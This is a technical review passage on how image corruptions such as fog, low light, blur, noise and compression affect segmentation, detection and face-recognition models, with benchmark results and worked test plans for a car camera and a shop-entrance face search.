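*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) describes a crowd-counting test that is a better model for surveillance. The test applies 23 corruptions at three severity levels to 2,432 images, producing 167,808 corrupted images, and orders most of the corruptions along the path from scene to recording. Several severity levels use quantities that have a meaning outside the program, such as an exposure multiplier for low light and the H.264 codec's quality setting for video compression. Hasan and Peng scale motion blur to the typical spacing between neighbouring heads, because a blur of 8 pixels matters little when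 heads are 100 pixels apart but a great deal when they are 10 apart. They also match the contrast and colour of their rain and snow to real photographs.

### What scene depth adds

ImageNet-C draws its fog as a random cloud texture, without regard to distance. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, used the depth of each pixel instead. Their fog follows the standard optical model:

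I = R · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d)

Fog can be added to a clear image by setting each pixel's brightness to Rt + A(1 − t), where R is the clean brightness, A is the brightness of the fog, and t = e^(−βd) is the share of light that gets through fog of density β over distance d. By a common definition, visibility is about 3/β, so β = 0.03 per metre corresponds to 100 metres. At this density, t is 0.74 at 10 metres and 0.09 at 80 metres. If a coat has a brightness of 50 and the wall behind it 100, the difference of 50 shrinks to 37 at 10 metres and 4.5 at 80 metres.

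Depth also makes blur more realistic. For motion blur, Kar and colleagues turn the image into a cloud of 3D points, move a virtual camera through it and combine the views. For defocus, they divide the scene into layers and blur each according to its distance from the plane in focus. When a corruption has a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they set its strength so that both score the same on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between two images.

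The full set has 20 corruptions. Applying 14 of them at five levels to 16,000 images gives about 1.1 million images. The other six change the viewpoint or make an object smaller or partly hidden, which alters the scene itself, so a test of image corruption should score them separately.

Most datasets have no depth measurements, but a depth-estimation network can supply approximate ones. On 1,280 images, a model's errors on images corrupted using estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors on the same images corrupted using true depth. In a second check on 200 images, errors on images with the depth-based focus blur correlated at 0.80 with errors on images blurred in Adobe After Effects, a professional editing program. Both checks compare synthetic images with other synthetic images, so neither shows that the method matches a real camera.

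### Recording real fog, night, rain and snow

The alternative is to photograph roads from a car in bad weather and at night. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) did this in Switzerland for *ACDC* and labelled 4,006 images, with 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow and 1,006 at night. They drove each route again in clear daytime weather and used GPS to pair every image with one taken from about the same spot on the second drive.

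Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the bad image, then used the clear image and the surrounding video to fill in the rest. A mask records the pixels whose labels changed at this second stage, so an assessor can separate errors on things a person could see in the bad image from errors on things they could not. The work took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,200 hours in all.

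Pairs of real recordings do not isolate the effect of the weather as exactly as a filter does, because the clear drive happened at another time, with other cars and pedestrians. Sakaridis and colleagues also mounted the camera in front of the windshield for the clear and night drives but behind it for fog, rain and snow, so the glass could cause part of any difference between clear and foggy images. They recorded one condition at a time and kept only the stretches where it was intense, so the set has no foggy nights and little light drizzle.

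### Whether synthetic tests predict real performance

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues tested this for segmentation in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025). They measured the mIoU of models trained on clean Cityscapes images, both on ACDC and on Cityscapes-C with all 15 corruption types at severity level 3. They list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features), from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across models, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

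| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 types | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The overall agreement is strong, and it was slightly stronger when Agnihotri and colleagues used each model's worst synthetic score instead of its mean. They conclude that researchers need not capture real corrupted images, but that is too strong for a safety assessment. A correlation of 0.759 accounts for only about 58% of the variation between models, and some of the correlation may reflect newer models being better at everything.

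The results for individual conditions are less reassuring. Synthetic fog was a poor guide to real fog, and frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals on the image, was apparently a better guide to real fog. The result for night was unsurprisingly weak, because the brightness filter makes images lighter. With only 26 models, these figures are also imprecise. A correlation of 0.349 is compatible with anything from no relationship to about 0.65, so frost's advantage over fog could be partly chance.

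Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss. If every model scored exactly half as much in real fog as in synthetic fog, the correlation would be 1, but the synthetic test would badly overstate how well a car's vision system works in real fog.

Other comparisons of synthetic and real corruptions gave conflicting results. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), every training method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs. But in *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about video, MiniCPM-V 4.5-8B beat Cosmos-Reason2-8B under all four synthetic driving corruptions and lost to it under all four of the corresponding real conditions.

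Synthetic tests are still the best way to learn which faults a system is sensitive to, because they change one thing at a time. For the faults that matter most, the assessor should check the results against recordings from the actual camera.

### Noise before and after the ISP

ImageNet-C and most of its successors corrupt finished colour images, so the noise they add never passes through an ISP. This difference is easiest to see in low-light tests.

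Suppose a pixel collects 1,000 electrons in daylight, with a read noise of 3 electrons. Its total noise is the square root of 1,009, or about 32 electrons. At one-twentieth of the light, the pixel collects 50 electrons, with a total noise of about 7.7. If a tester simulates this by dividing the daylight image's brightness by 20, the noise is also divided by 20, to about 1.6. The darkened image then has only about one-fifth of the noise of a real low-light image, so a detector that works on it may still fail at night.

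Adding Gaussian noise to the finished image only partly solves this. That noise has the same strength everywhere, unlike shot noise, and is independent from pixel to pixel. In a real camera, demosaicing spreads each error to neighbouring pixels, white balance amplifies some colours more than others, and smoothing removes some of both the grain and the detail. The resulting image tends to have blotchy, coloured noise and to lack fine texture.

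Cui, Yang and Harada (2025), in *RAW-Adapter*, therefore built RAW-Bench, which applies 17 types of corruption to raw sensor data. For low light they scale the raw signal x by a factor l between 0.05 and 0.4 and then add fresh noise. Measured in electrons, with read noise r, this amounts to

y = l · x + n, where n has a variance of r² + l · x

The original image already contains noise, which matters when the darkening is mild. At l = 0.4, the pixel above should have a noise of 20.2 electrons, but the scaled image has 12.7 before any is added. Adding the full 20.2 gives 23.9, about 18% too much. *Rawgment* (2022) describes a method that adds only the noise that is still needed.

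RAW-Bench also includes images with both low light and lens flare. A detector trained on normal images and given raw data scored 87.7% mAP on clean images, 74.9% in low light, 44.4% with lens flare and 17.5% with both. If the two losses had added up, the last score would have been about 32%. The detector is old, but the result is a good reason to test likely combinations, such as headlamps at night.

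When a test image combines several corruptions, the order of the steps matters. Fog and blur affect the light before it reaches the sensor, so they come first, followed by noise, the ISP and finally compression. If a tester adds noise first and then blurs the image over five pixels, the blur averages away more than half of the noise. Fog and blur calculations should also use raw values, which are proportional to light, since the ISP's tone curve distorts that relationship.

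RAW-Bench leaves out faults in the ISP itself, such as a wrong white balance. An assessor can produce these faults by running clean raw data through the camera's ISP with the wrong settings. When only finished images exist, software can estimate the raw data from them, except in saturated areas.

### Tests that vary a real camera's settings

Some recent test sets use repeated photographs of the same subject instead of simulated corruption. ImageNet-ES contains photographs of pictures displayed on a screen. Its successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, introduced in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), uses printed pictures under a wider range of lighting. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), each scene has 27 manual exposures (every combination of three ISO, three shutter speed and three aperture settings) and five automatic ones. With 1,000 pictures and six lighting conditions,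 that makes 192,000 test images.

For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed real objects under controlled light, changing the camera settings in small steps. Models for classification, detection and visual question answering were sensitive to large changes in exposure and to very small changes in settings.

Photographing prints introduces its own problems, as Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) show in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*. They printed and photographed 20 of the ImageNet-ES-Diverse pictures again in four ways. Enlarging the print, with the same lens setting, raised average accuracy under automatic exposure from 53.9% to 86.3%. On the published images, Lens, a method that chooses camera settings to suit the model, had beaten automatic exposure 49.0% to 28.4%, but automatic exposure was slightly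 ahead in all four new versions. Twenty pictures are too few to settle which method is better, but a 32-point effect from print size alone is hard to dismiss. Anyone running such a test should record the print size, distance, focal length and lighting, and repeat the test with at least one other arrangement.

### Common mistakes

The most common problem is severity levels with no physical unit. Becker and colleagues measured how much each level changes an image and found uneven steps even within the ImageNet-C family. For some corruptions, a higher level did not reliably mean more distortion. Their measurements help compare toolkits, but they do not show whether a level occurs in practice. To judge that, the assessor needs levels expressed in units such as metres of visibility, milliseconds of exposure or megabits per second, and camera logs that show which values are realistic.

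An average score can hide the faults that matter for a given camera. ImageNet-C gives each of its 15 corruption types equal weight, so snow, frost and fog would make up a fifth of the score for a camera inside a shop, and video compression, which affects every frame it records, would not count at all. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* identified two further gaps, a uniform border around the image and an obstruction in front of it. Good results on ImageNet-C did not carry over to either, which is a concern for any camera whose lens can get dirty. The assessor should report each fault separately and, if a single figure is unavoidable, weight the faults by how often they occur.

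The training data may also include the test corruptions. Leaving out the exact filters is not enough. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) found that training on altered images that merely look similar to the test corruptions can raise the score considerably. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on web images, which already include blurred and compressed pictures. They offer six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear in such training data.

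Training a car's vision model on foggy images should help it handle fog, but its score on foggy test images is then no longer evidence of how it will handle types of corruption it hasn't trained on. A sensible plan is to keep a few types of corruption secret from the developers until the final test.

Finally, corruption can make a label wrong by hiding what it marks. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the coat 80 metres away differs from the wall by only 0.4 brightness levels. An 8-bit image, which stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, cannot reliably record that difference, so no model could find the coat by its contrast. Counting this as a model error confuses information missing from the image with a failure of the model. Hasan and Peng remove the labels of people who are no longer visible, which affects 7 of their 23 corruptions, and adjust the error for the smaller number of people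 left.

A test set for cars should keep the label of a pedestrian hidden by corruption, because the pedestrian is still on the road. The assessor should mark such objects as invisible and calculate two scores. The score on visible objects measures the model's performance, while the score on all objects measures how much the whole system misses and helps determine whether the car should slow down. In a face search, the person's identity also stays the same as the image gets worse, but below some quality the correct output is no candidate.

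### A worked test matrix

The first example is a car's front camera that feeds a pedestrian detector and a segmentation model. The assessor starts with 500 clean, labelled raw frames from the same type of camera, recorded on routes that the training data did not cover. To avoid near-duplicates, frames should be at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, the rule Sakaridis and colleagues used. The levels below are illustrative, and values from real cars' logs should replace them.

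| Fault in the car camera | Where to apply it | Levels | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Raw data, using depth | Visibility of 200, 100 and 50 m | 3 |
| Blur from driving at 30 m/s | Raw data, using depth | Exposure of 5, 10 and 20 ms | 3 |
| Water drops on the windshield | Raw data | 2, 5 and 10% of the frame | 3 |
| Defocus | Raw data | Blur disc of 2, 4 and 8 pixels | 3 |
| Glare | Raw data | Stray light at 5, 15 and 30% of full range | 3 |
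| Low light | Raw data, with new noise | 40, 20 and 5% of the light | 3 |
| Wrong white balance | ISP settings | Off by 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 kelvin | 3 |
| Fog in low light; glare in low light; drops with blur | In pipeline order | Middle level of each | 3 |

Applying 24 corruption conditions to 500 clean images gives 12,000 corrupted images. To check the synthetic results, the assessor adds 100 recorded frames each of fog, night, rain and snow, and 400 matching clear frames. The total, including the clean originals, is 13,300 images. The recorded part is small because labelling the 400 frames of fog, night, rain and snow would take about 1,320 hours at the pace of the ACDC annotators. To test for lost frames, removing 1, 3 or 10 frames from each of 50 short video clips would add 150 test clips.

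The second example is a fixed camera at a shop entrance whose stills go to a face search. The assessor films 400 volunteers walking in, takes one clean still of each, and enrols good portraits of 200 of them in the gallery. The stills of the other 200 are used for mate-absent searches.

| Fault in the shop camera | Where to apply it | Levels | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small face | Raw data | 40, 20 and 10 pixels between the pupils | 3 |
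| Blur from walking at 1.5 m/s | Raw data | Exposure of 10, 20 and 40 ms | 3 |
| Bright doorway behind the face | Raw data, with new noise | Face at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of normal brightness | 3 |
| Low light | Raw data, with new noise | 40, 20 and 5% of the light | 3 |
| Compression | After the ISP, on the whole clip | 4, 2 and 1 megabits per second | 3 |
| Export | After compression | Re-encoding; then a screenshot; then enlargement | 3 |
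| Low light, blur and compression; small face and compression | In pipeline order | Middle level of each | 2 |

Applying these 20 conditions to the 400 clean stills gives 8,000 corrupted ones. The test set also includes the clean stills and 200 real recordings, half from a winter evening and half from a bright morning, for a total of 8,600. If the camera does not output raw data, the assessor can dim the lights and film some of the volunteers again.

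The test's precision depends more on the number of people than on the number of images. If none of the 200 mate-absent searches returns a wrong candidate, the true false positive identification rate (FPIR) could still be as high as about 1.5%. The same result over the National Physical Laboratory's 3,914 mate-absent searches would bring that limit below 0.1%. A shop that plans to search every customer's face needs a test closer to that size, with more people rather than more copies of the same 200 faces.

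## Measuring the damage to segmentation and object detection

The assessor runs the model on each clean image and its corrupted copies, then compares the scores. Kamann and Rother (2019) adapted the two ImageNet-C scores to segmentation in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, again dividing each model's result by that of a reference model.

### Corruption degradation and its relative form

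Kamann and Rother call 1 − mIoU a model's degradation, D. For each type of corruption, they calculate two ratios, summing over the severity levels s:

CD = sum of D(model, s) / sum of D(reference, s)

rCD = sum of [D(model, s) − D(model, clean)] / sum of [D(reference, s) − D(reference, clean)]

Corruption degradation (CD) compares a model's error on corrupted images with that of a reference model. Relative corruption degradation (rCD) compares how much each model's performance drops from clean to corrupted images. A value below 100% on either measure favours the model over the reference. The same formulas work for object detection with mAP in place of mIoU.

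Suppose that, at a single severity level, blur lowers a model's mIoU from 0.80 to 0.50 and the reference's from 0.70 to 0.45. The model's CD is 0.50 / 0.55, or 91%, and its rCD is 0.30 / 0.25, or 120%. The CD is below 100% because the model labels blurred images better than the reference does. The rCD is above 100% because the model started with a higher mIoU and lost more of it to blur.

CD is the better guide for choosing between two models for a blurry camera, because it reflects the quality of the labels each model will produce from that camera's images. rCD helps to judge how well a clean score predicts performance on corrupted images, and whether a new version of a model has become more fragile. It should not be the only basis for a purchase, because it can make poor models look good. A model whose score falls from 0.20 on clean images to 0.15 on corrupted ones has an rCD of only 20%,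 because its clean score was already low, but its CD is 155%.

### What the DeepLabv3+ study found

Kamann and Rother trained segmentation networks on clean images and tested them on almost 400,000 corrupted ones, made from Cityscapes and two general photo collections, PASCAL VOC 2012 and ADE20K. They focused on DeepLabv3+, a leading network of the time, with six backbones. They used 16 corruptions from the ImageNet-C family and added three of their own: noise that is stronger in dark areas, realistic lens blur and geometric distortion.

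The table gives Cityscapes results for DeepLabv3+ with its best backbone, Xception-71, and for GSCNN, which scores higher on clean images. Each figure is an average over severity levels, but the noise figures include only the three mildest levels because the damage was so severe.

| Corruption | DeepLabv3+ mIoU | GSCNN mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Lens blur | 0.764 | 0.803 |
| Geometric distortion | 0.710 | 0.427 |
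| Brightness | 0.680 | 0.759 |
| Fog | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| Motion blur | 0.641 | 0.589 |
| Defocus | 0.609 | 0.584 |
| Noise, stronger in dark areas | 0.502 | 0.297 |
| JPEG compression | 0.402 | 0.120 |
| Frost | 0.202 | 0.326 |
| Snow | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.149 | 0.055 |

Corruptions that disturb fine texture, such as noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression, generally did more harm than blur or changes in brightness. This fits the idea that networks trained on clean images depend heavily on texture.

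GSCNN was the better network on clean images and in fog, but it nearly failed under JPEG compression. Relative to DeepLabv3+ with the small MobileNet-V2 backbone, GSCNN had a CD of 121% and an rCD of 154% under compression, compared with 82% and 86% for Xception-71. Clean-image scores would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a network for heavily compressed video.

rCD can exaggerate small differences, as the lens blur row shows. MobileNet-V2 lost only 0.015 to this blur and Xception-71 lost 0.022, which gives an rCD of 147% for a difference that hardly matters. Kamann and Rother left lens blur out of their averages for this reason.

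The table doesn't show whether Gaussian noise or the more realistic noise, which is stronger in dark areas, does more damage at equal strength. The realistic noise seems far less harmful, but every level of it in the average was weaker than the mildest Gaussian noise. Kamann and Rother measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.4 for the realistic noise at the third severity level, against 13.2 for Gaussian noise at the first.

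Kamann and Rother retrained DeepLabv3+ about a hundred times, changing one component at a time, to find out which design choices matter. Atrous convolutions, filters that skip neighbouring pixels to cover a wider area, helped on street scenes. Without them, mIoU fell from 0.149 to 0.077 under Gaussian noise and from 0.609 to 0.579 under defocus. They probably help with defocus because blur makes neighbouring pixels nearly identical, so a filter that skips some of them takes in more information. On PASCAL VOC, which has few small, distant objects, atrous convolutions did not help against blur.

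The Dense Prediction Cell, a component designed by an automated search to maximise clean accuracy, did the opposite. It raised the clean score from 0.786 to 0.788, but cut mIoU from 0.108 to 0.028 under impulse noise and from 0.402 to 0.320 under JPEG compression. Kamann and Rother suspect that the search overfitted to clean images. These results also show why an assessor should report raw scores beside the ratios. Under impulse noise, the network lost about three-quarters of its remaining score, yet its CD against the original design is only 109%, because the error of both versions was already close to the maximum.

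Within the DeepLabv3+ family, backbones with better clean scores usually had a smaller relative loss under corruption (rCD). Among the other networks, rCD rose slightly with clean accuracy.

### Newer designs in SemSegBench and DetecBench

Most of those networks relied on convolutions, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, soon seemed more robust. *SegFormer* (2021) reported strong results for a transformer on Cityscapes-C. *Panoptic SegFormer* (2021) added evidence that the backbone is only part of the explanation. Its model beat MaskFormer, with the same Swin-L transformer backbone, by 2.9 points on clean images and 5.5 points on corrupted ones. The difference had to come from the later layers, which turn features into labelled regions, or from how the models learned to use them.

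*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. It tests the segmentation models on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, and the detectors on these plus a set of depth-based corruptions, including fog, low light and two kinds of camera motion. It rates each model by its worst score under any corruption at severity level 3, so a detector that scores 0.45 in noise, 0.40 in snow and 0.02 in motion blur gets 0.02.

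In both tasks, models with transformer backbones had clearly better worst-case scores than most convolutional ones. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional backbone that borrows design ideas from transformers, came close to them in detection. Several detectors, including DINO and DDQ-DETR, held up relatively well with a large modern backbone but very poorly with the older ResNet-50. In segmentation, InternImage generalised best but still lost a lot of accuracy. Model size helped only moderately, and backbone type seemed to matter more.

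Accuracy on clean images partly predicted the ranking. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports a strong correlation for detectors. For segmentation, it calls the correlation strong in one place and only "some correlation" in another. Even so, the best detectors scored very low on their worst corruptions, largely because nearly all of them collapsed under depth-based fog and motion blur. Scores on clean images have also risen faster over the years than scores on corrupted ones.

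The worst score across corruption types is useful for safety because good results in snow cannot offset a failure under blur. But it depends on how strong the tester made each corruption, so the assessor should report which corruption produced it and at what strength.

### Nineteen faults on the same street scenes

Panoptic segmentation labels every pixel and also outlines each object separately. Its usual score is panoptic quality (PQ):

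PQ = sum of IoU over matched objects / (TP + ½ FP + ½ FN)

TP is the number of predicted objects that match a real one, FP is the number that don't, and FN is the number of real objects the model missed. Suppose a scene has ten pedestrians and the model outlines nine, seven of which match a real pedestrian with an average IoU of 0.8. PQ is then (7 × 0.8) / (7 + 2/2 + 3/2), or 0.59.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving*, applied 19 faults, most at three severity levels, to the 500 Cityscapes validation images. The resulting dataset, D-Cityscapes+, extends their earlier degraded version of Cityscapes. They later published a journal version of the study, *Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Degraded Automotive Cameras Data* (2025). The table shows the PQ of OneFormer, their best model, with a ConvNeXt-L backbone.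 Its PQ on the clean images was 0.685.

| Fault | Mildest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.484 | 0.115 |
| Snow | 0.501 | 0.205 |
| Impulse noise | 0.580 | 0.227 |
| Defocus | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Motion blur | 0.557 | 0.286 |
| Drops on the lens | 0.385 | 0.316 |
| Rain | 0.609 | 0.366 |
| Compression | 0.598 | 0.438 |
| Darkness | 0.642 | 0.535 |
| Fog | 0.650 | 0.593 |
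| Strong light | 0.670 | 0.639 |
| Mud on the lens | 0.667 | 0.647 |

Wang and colleagues call Gaussian noise and drops on the lens the most harmful faults. Drops were the worst fault at the mildest level, but snow, impulse noise and both kinds of blur did more damage at the strongest level.

The order partly reflects the strengths chosen for each corruption. The fog levels correspond to visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, so even the thickest fog leaves most nearby traffic easy to see. The rain levels are 50, 100 and 200 millimetres per hour, and 50 is already a torrential downpour. The table therefore doesn't show that a car copes better with fog than with rain. The damage from drops also doesn't increase steadily with level, since PQ rose from 0.385 at the first level to 0.420 at the second before falling to 0.316.

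The comparison between models is more reliable because every model was tested on the same images. Panoptic-DeepLab and EfficientPS had almost identical clean scores, 0.630 and 0.628, and OneFormer's was only about 0.07 higher. Under the mildest sensor noise, Panoptic-DeepLab averaged 0.146 across four kinds of noise, EfficientPS 0.281 and OneFormer 0.557. Wang and colleagues attribute better robustness to transformer backbones, but the best average came from ConvNeXt-L, which is convolutional. OneFormer did better with Swin-L, a transformer, under the strongest snow, drops and compression.

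PQ averages over classes, so it does not show which classes a fault removes first. Other studies suggest that small, distant and rare objects go first. In the DeepLabv3+ study, blur caused the networks to miss distant people or confuse them with riders, and in one example large areas of road were labelled as pavement. *CAM-Seg* (2025) tested a different kind of segmentation model with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The model remained stable up to a noise level of 50%, and beyond that rare and small objects suffered most. The order can vary with the fault, since a drop on the lens can hide a nearby truck as easily as a distant cyclist.

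### How much compression is too much

In *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression*, Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon at Durham University measured how much compression harms performance on five tasks. For the four tasks that use single images, they varied the JPEG quality setting, where a lower number means heavier compression. The networks, including SegNet for segmentation and Faster R-CNN for detection, are old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

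| Task and measure | Quality 95 | Quality 50 | Quality 15 | Quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mIoU | 0.454 | 0.438 | 0.338 | 0.265 |
| Object detection, mAP | 0.703 | 0.666 | 0.545 | 0.187 |
| Human pose, mAP | 0.711 | 0.655 | 0.413 | 0.098 |
| Depth, error (lower is better) | 0.0588 | 0.0587 | 0.0599 | 0.0749 |

A JPEG quality of about 15, where Poyser and colleagues put the threshold for significant losses, is too low to use as a working limit. At 15, the detector had already lost 22% of its score and the pose model 42%. The researchers tested no setting between 50 and 15, so the sharp decline could begin anywhere in that range.

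They also describe segmentation as highly resilient, but how resilient it appears depends on the measure. At quality 5, the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by only 14%, from 0.911 to 0.782, but mIoU fell by 42%. Large regions such as road and sky make up most of the pixels and survive heavy compression better than small objects.

The fifth task was recognising human actions in video compressed with H.264, where a higher constant rate factor (CRF) means heavier compression. The model combined one network for single frames with another for motion between frames. Poyser and colleagues place the threshold at a CRF of 40, and the single-frame results support this, with accuracy falling from 78.9% at a CRF of 23 to 74.6% at 40 and 44.2% at 50. But the motion network's accuracy fell from 70.1% to 44.9% between CRFs of 23 and 25. That drop may partly reflect how the network was trained, but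 a compression limit based on still images may still be unsafe for a component that measures movement.

In *Data Quality Matters*, Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) compressed 2,126 street images from the KITTI car-camera dataset and ran two recent models on them, YOLO11m for detection and Mask2Former for segmentation. They found changes at every compression setting, including a JPEG quality of 90, and accuracy fell most on small objects.

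This does not contradict the Durham results, because the two studies measure different things. Poyser and colleagues compared the output with human labels, while Steinhauser and colleagues compared it with the same model's output on the original image, including its mistakes. Suppose a detector finds eight of ten pedestrians before compression and eight afterwards, but misses a different two. Its recall stays at 0.8, but its output changes for up to four people. Accuracy against human labels matters most for deciding whether a camera feed is good enough, while agreement with the original output matters when engineers replay compressed recordings to learn what a car would have done with the uncompressed feed.

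Both car-camera studies also tested whether image-quality measures could predict the damage. LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them, predicted it well in both. Its correlation with the segmentation score was −0.87 in Steinhauser and colleagues' test and −0.98 for OneFormer in the panoptic study. The correlations are negative because a higher LPIPS means a larger difference between the images. For detection, the correlation was weaker, at −0.74. LPIPS needs a clean copy of the image, so it can help set severity levels but cannot be used to rate a live frame on its own. NIQE and BRISQUE, which need no clean copy, correlated much less closely with PQ.

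### Large pretrained and promptable models

Recent segmentation models are trained on far larger and more varied image collections than earlier ones, and some accept a prompt, such as a click or the name of an object. Results from 2026 suggest that the newest models withstand corruption much better than their predecessors, though most of the evidence comes from fields other than driving.

*ActiveSAM* (2026) tested methods built on SAM 3, a model that segments whatever a text prompt names, under four ImageNet-C corruptions at the strongest severity level. They stayed far ahead of methods built on CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, whose average mIoU fell below 0.20 under Gaussian noise. The paper's own method scored lower than another SAM 3 method under motion blur on one dataset.

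In *ROSE-SAM3*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied six corruptions to eight sets of aerial images. Their method, also built on SAM 3, averaged an mIoU of 0.573 on clean images and 0.547 on corrupted ones. With Gaussian noise, the average fell to 0.524. These losses are small compared with those of DeepLabv3+, but the tests used only one strength per corruption, and many classes in aerial images cover large areas. The comparison with rival methods is also uncertain, because the paper lists a higher average for ActiveSAM on corrupted images (0.500) than on clean ones (0.479). Noise and blur are unlikely to improve a model's results, so the two figures may come from different settings.

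*PGE-SAM* (2026), by contrast, reports that promptable models designed for clean images degrade significantly under noise, blur or low resolution, and *Towards Any-Quality Image Segmentation via Generative and Adaptive Latent Space Enhancement* (2026) describes the same weakness in the original SAM. Both papers propose a remedy, which gives the researchers some reason to stress the problem. Still, older versions of SAM remain in use, and an assessor should not assume that SAM 3's results apply to them.

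For road scenes, results depend heavily on how developers adapt the pretrained model. *The Constant Eye* (2026) found that features from DINOv3, a large pretrained backbone, stayed consistent when the same driving scene changed in appearance. This is promising, but stable features do not guarantee correct labels. *U-SEG* (2026) could not get the earlier DINOv2 to match an ordinary ResNet-50 on clean Cityscapes images, despite many attempts. On the more varied ADE20K, however, a small DINOv2 model easily beat ResNet-50. *U-SEG* attributes the Cityscapes result to the dataset having too little variety for adapting the backbone.

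Test methods have improved less than the models. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) simulates night driving on Cityscapes by darkening images with a fixed brightness curve and adding Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues had already rejected such curves for street scenes because real nights have uneven light and saturated lamps. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well a new model handles night driving.

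### How an average hides a lost pedestrian

A pedestrian 50 metres away covers about one twenty-fifth as many pixels as the same person at 10 metres. Suppose a test set contains 20 pedestrians at each distance, and fog makes a model miss all the distant ones while it labels the near ones perfectly. The distant pedestrians make up only 1/26 of the pedestrian pixels, so the IoU for the class falls from 1 to 0.96. Cityscapes has 19 classes, so mIoU falls by only about 0.002, even though the model has missed half the pedestrians.

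The obvious first step is to report each class separately. *Effect of image quality in computer vision for semantic segmentation* (Anghel, 2022), a student thesis on compression, motion blur and shot noise, does this because people and vehicles can matter more than vegetation or sky. In the example above, however, even the pedestrian score would look excellent, so the assessor also has to count individual people and sort them by distance.

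The figures below are invented to show what such a report could look like for a detector running on 30-frame-per-second video of pedestrians in fog, with visibility of 100 metres. "Found" means the detector detected the pedestrian in a chosen test frame.

| Distance | Pedestrians | Found, clean | Found, fog | Longest gap in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 m | 120 | 119 | 118 | 1 frame |
| 20 to 50 m | 150 | 144 | 120 | 6 frames |
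| 50 to 80 m | 50 | 45 | 20 | 24 frames |

Overall recall falls from 96% to 81%, but for pedestrians more than 50 metres away it falls from 90% to 40%. With only 50 pedestrians in that group, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 28% and 54%, and the range would be wider if many of them came from the same few clips. The report should therefore give the number of people in each group as well as the percentage. It should also give the number of false detections, because a detector can achieve high recall by wrongly marking many other objects as pedestrians.

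All these counts should use the confidence threshold that the car applies. Poyser and colleagues observed that heavy compression reduced both the number of detected objects and the detector's confidence in them. If a pedestrian's confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.45 and the car ignores anything below 0.50, the car misses the pedestrian. Average precision might not change, because it depends on how detections rank by confidence relative to each other.

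Results should also be reported separately for each condition, with the worst one named. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), which introduced the WildDash2 benchmark, analyses results by visual hazard and checks whether each hazard's effect is statistically significant. This check is valuable for rare conditions, where a few difficult images can look like a pattern.

### Stability from frame to frame

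The last column of the table covers how errors are spread over time, which no single-frame score can measure. A detector that misses a pedestrian in 20 of 100 frames has a recall of 80%, whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. At 30 frames per second, an isolated miss lasts a thirtieth of a second, but 20 in a row last two-thirds of a second, during which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 20 metres. For detection, the longest run of missed frames for each pedestrian is therefore a simple and informative figure.

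For segmentation, the assessor can estimate how each pixel moves between two frames, shift the model's labels for the first frame to match, and calculate the mIoU between the shifted labels and the model's labels for the second frame. This calculation should exclude areas that were hidden in the first frame. With synthetic corruption, it is best to estimate the movement from the clean video, because noise and blur would otherwise affect the movement estimates as well as the model. The score needs no human labels, so it can cover long recordings. The assessor must also report an accuracy score, because a model that labels every pixel as road in every frame would get a perfect stability score.

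The corruption must also behave realistically over time. Sensor noise changes with every frame, while mud stays in place on the lens for minutes or hours. If a tester draws a new random mud pattern for each frame, a pedestrian hidden in one frame will usually reappear in the next, so the test will show harmless-looking flicker instead of a lasting blind spot.

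## Measuring the damage to face recognition

Face recognition software gives each pair of images it compares a similarity score, and the operator's rules convert that score into a name or a "no match". Corruption changes the scores. Whether the change leads to a missed person or a wrong name depends on the rules, so two studies of the same kind of blur can report opposite effects on false positives.

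### From embeddings to decisions

ArcFace turns each face into an embedding of 512 numbers. The software scales every embedding to a length of 1 and compares two of them, a and b, by cosine similarity:

s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ... + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂

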